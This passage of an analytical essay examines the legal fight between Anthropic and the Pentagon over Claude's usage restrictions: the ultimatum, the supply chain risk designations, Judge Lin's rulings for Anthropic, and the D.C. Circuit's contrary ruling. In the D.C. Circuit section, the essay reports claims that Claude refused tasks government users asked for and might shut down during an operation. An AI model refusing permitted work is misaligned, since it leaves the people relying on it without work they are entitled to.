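A contract is quick to write, and the Pentagon cannot loosen its terms without the company's agreement. But a company that cannot see classified work may never discover a breach, and its main remedy if it discovers one is to end the contract. OpenAI says it could do that if the Pentagon broke its terms. The Pentagon would then lose one of several suppliers, which is a much smaller threat than losing Claude was in February.

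Technical safeguards depend less on anyone reporting a breach, because they can detect or refuse a request when someone makes it. They also make mistakes, and the customer has to trust the company not to change the safeguards unreasonably. The Pentagon can avoid them by choosing a model with fewer filters.

A statute applies to the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses. It is harder to enforce against secret surveillance, though better records would help inspectors and congressional committees. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of how covered weapons select their targets, and would give its operational testing office a larger role. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

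The bills would also settle only part of the original dispute. A law like Slotkin's would ban most of the surveillance that Anthropic objected to, so the company would no longer need its own clause. But the Senate text would still let the Pentagon use a drone that picks its own targets, provided the drone passed review and an operator could stop it. Anthropic could still refuse to supply Claude for that drone, and the Pentagon could insist on a supplier that accepted such use.

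## Why the Pentagon cut ties: the restrictions, access to Claude, or retaliation

After the emails came out, The Next Web concluded that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about limits on Claude's use, though for months it had looked like a dispute about access to the model. The emails mostly support this. Amodei and Michael argued for three months about two restrictions while the Pentagon already had Claude on its classified networks, and Amodei offered to keep supplying it during any transition. The government gave up its own access to the model on 27 February. When Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" that day, he meant use for every lawful purpose, which would have required removing the restrictions.

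This reading explains why the two sides failed to agree, but not what the government did next. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally goes elsewhere, but the government called an American company a national security risk and told every federal agency to drop it and defense contractors to stop dealing with it. One court has found that this was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while another has found that part of it was a lawful response to a supplier the Pentagon could not rely on.

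### The ultimatum of 24 February

According to Heck's sworn account, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed, Hegseth told Amodei and Heck at a meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He didn't suggest that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

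At the end of the meeting he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

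The first threat implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep, which is hard to reconcile with the second threat's premise that Claude is too important to lose. Judge Lin thought the second threat was inconsistent with any real belief that Anthropic might secretly poison its model.

A defender of Hegseth could answer that forcing Anthropic to deliver and replacing Anthropic are both ways to deal with the military's dependence on Claude.

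That is a fair answer if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude, but a poor one if he feared sabotage. Compulsion would give Anthropic more reason to tamper with its next model, and the Pentagon would be committing itself to install that model. The threats make most sense as pressure to accept the contract term. When the deadline came, Hegseth chose the penalty that would end the Pentagon's supply of Claude, which counts against the idea that access mattered most to him.

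### The posts of 27 February

In a post before the deadline expired, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

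In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose the ban, but he never withdrew it, and the government's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it.

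Agencies obeyed Trump within hours. The State Department told staff in an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the head of the agency that regulates housing finance announced that it was ending all use of the company's products. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In its own evidence in the lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in force. The government did not rebut the estimate.

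The ban extended to a housing regulator and the Food and Drug Administration, neither of which runs military operations. The Pentagon's fears about Claude on a classified network, even if justified, do not explain a ban this broad.

### The two March designations

Hegseth's formal designations of 3 March rested on two laws, which is why two courts ended up with the dispute.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, when Congress worried that foreign governments or other enemies could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computer systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets an agency exclude a supplier of information technology and bar contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply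 Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), written the day Anthropic filed its challenge, explains that a company that wants to challenge such an exclusion must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
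| What it covers | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute itself | Required beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic could sue | Federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |

The most important difference is that the 2011 law refers to "an adversary" and the 2018 law to "any person." To call Anthropic a risk under the 2011 law, Hegseth had to treat an American company with a Top Secret clearance as something like an enemy, which the 2018 law did not require.

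Both laws require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude and accept Amodei's offer to help with the transition. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not have dealt with contractors that used Claude in their own products. Judge Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing rules on subcontractors seemed to cover it.

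### The March injunction and the April order

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that she found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary.

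The injunction suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under § 3252, restoring the situation as it stood on the morning of 27 February. But it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still move to other suppliers by lawful means.

Anthropic had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit appeals court to suspend the designation under § 4713 while it considered the case. Three judges refused on 8 April, during the war with Iran. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

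Judge Lin's injunction stayed in force, and The Next Web was wrong to write in July that an appeals court had "reversed" it in April. The April ruling came from the D.C. Circuit, which had no power over a district court in California. It was hearing a separate case, about a separate designation under a separate law, and it only declined to suspend a decision the Pentagon had already made. The government had appealed against Judge Lin's injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but it did not ask for an emergency order to lift it.

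The April order also gave Hegseth little support. The judges called Anthropic's objections substantial and agreed to hear the case quickly. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* made this point in response to Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who had implied otherwise. It also noted that the administration was reportedly complying with the injunction and letting government staff and contractors keep using Claude.

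### Judge Lin's final judgment

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her 59-page order rests on free speech, due process and the limits of § 3252.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for speaking about public matters. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

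The government argued that a contract dispute is not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, because Amodei was discussing how far the government should be able to use powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern even in a negotiation. She relied heavily on the government's own words to judge its motive. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk from Anthropic had grown because the company was using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials rarely put such a reason in writing, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence for retaliation.

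She also noted that Michael kept negotiating, and even thought a deal was close on 4 March, while Trump and Hegseth punished the company in public. She took this as a sign that the officials minded the company's public criticism more than its position in the private negotiations. At the July hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

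On due process, Judge Lin found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. That court had found that Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company", was entitled to notice unless the government showed a particular need for urgency. Judge Lin saw no urgency in Anthropic's case. With a chance to reply, the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about its control over Claude.

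Under § 3252, she held that a company does not become an "adversary" by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term. In her view Congress had written the law for hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's own rules required:

- He asserted that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any.
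- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, without the explanation of alternatives that Congress had asked for.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company.

The timing also looked bad for the government. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, and Michael finished the memorandum justifying it the following Monday. Everything the government offered in support was written after the order or for the lawsuit, except a contractor's preliminary report that contained no evidence of the alleged risk.

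Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked any authority to give such an order. She also ruled for several agencies that had not acted on the ban or had taken only interim steps. But Gellis and Masnick (2026), in *supply chain risk*, report that Anthropic got a permanent injunction and an order canceling Hegseth's actions, which was all the relief it had asked for.

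### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from Anthropic's own statement that it trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He added that a dispute over a military operation abroad had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The majority found this ample support for treating continued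 use of Claude as a national security risk.

This resembles the point Katsas and Rao pressed at the May hearing, and it is more persuasive than Michael's claims about a remote shutdown. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail.

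The evidence is weaker than the opinion suggests, though. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. Katsas also says the dispute over the military operation was about whether the contract barred the use, but Michael's own memorandum said the contract permitted it.

The ruling also depends on what "otherwise manipulate" means. The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage, so it could mean only hostile acts of the same kind, but it could also cover any deliberate shaping of how a product behaves. Anthropic complains that the majority's reading requires no evidence of bad motive. OpenAI might pose the same kind of risk under such a broad reading, because it keeps control of the classifiers that check what the Pentagon asks its models to do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes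 the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The majority addressed the constitutional claims briefly and rejected them. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

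That last finding does not quite contradict Judge Lin's. She had said that the government punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the Pentagon's position during negotiations, and had made no such claim about the company wanting AI regulation in general. Someone could accept the majority's point about regulation and still think she was right.

Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, probably omits the word "not" when it says Henderson argued in her dissent that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so it is unlikely to be her reason for dissenting. Bloomberg Government also reported that she sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

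### Refusal, distrust or public criticism

The two courts were judging much the same events, and the evidence on motive points both ways.

The ultimatum is the best evidence that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation only if Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Amodei had already aired his concerns in his January essay and to The New York Times, and nothing had happened to the company. OpenAI shared those concerns and still won a contract once it accepted the clause.

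Heck's account of what Hegseth said at the time suggests that Anthropic could have escaped punishment by signing. Judge Lin inferred the opposite from the government's fear of hidden changes to Claude. But the government described that fear in a legal filing months later, so Heck's account is better evidence.

The public criticism better explains the severity of the response. The record shows no supply chain concern about Anthropic until newspapers had reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth then announced the penalties on social media, in language about arrogance and ideology, before anyone had written the assessment meant to justify them. The timing alone proves little, because the deadline fell the day after Amodei's statement, which was both a refusal and a criticism. The language of the announcements and the breadth of the ban are harder to explain by the refusal alone.

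The Pentagon probably did distrust Anthropic as a supplier to some extent, and Michael reasonably worried that the company might keep raising objections. But the government did not act as if it expected sabotage. It kept using Claude for months after declaring it a risk, and Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of service while forbidding its contractors to use the same product. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. An agency might accept some risk to get an unusually good tool, but taking a cybersecurity model from a company it suspected of sabotage would be reckless.

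Anthropic's refusal seems to have started the punishment, and its public criticism probably made it much broader. Amodei gave employees a more political explanation on 27 February, writing that the administration disliked the company for not supporting Trump and for supporting AI regulation. Trump's "RADICAL LEFT" language fits that explanation. The months of negotiation count against it, because the administration was willing to sign a contract with Anthropic if the company dropped two clauses.

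### Michael's xAI stock

Michael held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, which may also have given him a financial interest in the outcome. The Next Web, crediting The Guardian and ProPublica, reports that he held other AI investments too.

This is a good reason why someone else should have assessed the risk from Anthropic. Judge Lin criticized his double role as negotiator and risk assessor, but that criticism did not rely on the stock.

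Michael's holdings are much weaker evidence of why the Pentagon cut ties. Hegseth had imposed the all-lawful-uses clause on every vendor, and he and Trump announced the ban before Michael wrote his memorandum. Michael was also still sending Anthropic contract language on 4 March, which an official who wanted to push out a competitor for profit would have had little reason to do. The Next Web does not report the value of the holdings or whether he still had them during the talks, and either fact could change how serious the conflict of interest looks.

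### How both rulings can stand

The rulings are in tension, but they concern different decisions, and neither court has to follow the other. Judge Lin struck down the designation under § 3252, which covers only risks posed by an adversary, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under § 4713, which covers risks posed by any person. The D.C. Circuit did not review Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's order to contractors. Judge Lin could not review the § 4713 exclusion because Congress assigned that review to the D.C. Circuit.

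The D.C. Circuit's and Judge Lin's rulings come closest to conflicting on due process. Both describe a similar sequence, in which the Pentagon acted first and Anthropic could object afterward. The 2018 law allows that order if an urgent national security interest requires it, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had met the Constitution's requirements. Judge Lin found no urgency that could excuse acting first. The six-month phase-out makes her view easier to accept, because if the Pentagon could wait until September to complete it, it could probably have given Anthropic a week to respond in writing.

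In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Other federal agencies can still use Claude, and defense contractors can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic has therefore kept most of its market but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It might have lost that customer anyway, since Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

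Neither court decided whether a company or the government should set the limits on military AI. Judge Lin ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that says no. She did not say that the two restrictions were wise or that the Pentagon had to accept them. The D.C. Circuit came a little closer to the question. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority said the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". But the case was about whether the Pentagon could exclude a product. The court did not hold that a company must sell a model without limits, and it did not rule on whether the uses Anthropic refused would be legal. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has considered whether he could have forced Anthropic to drop the restrictions.

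### The rehearing request and the government's appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or through the full court (rehearing en banc). In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier cases and with Judge Lin's judgment. The conflict with Lin's judgment is the least likely to help, since a district court's view does not bind an appeals court. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns that other American businesses could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

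The court had apparently not answered the rehearing request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially without a count of the requests the court turned down. Even if the full court rehears the case, it could still side with the Pentagon.

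The government's appeal in California has made little progress. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the D.C. Circuit has now ruled. But the appeal concerns the temporary injunction from March, which Judge Lin's final judgment in August has since superseded. It is unclear whether the government has appealed that judgment.
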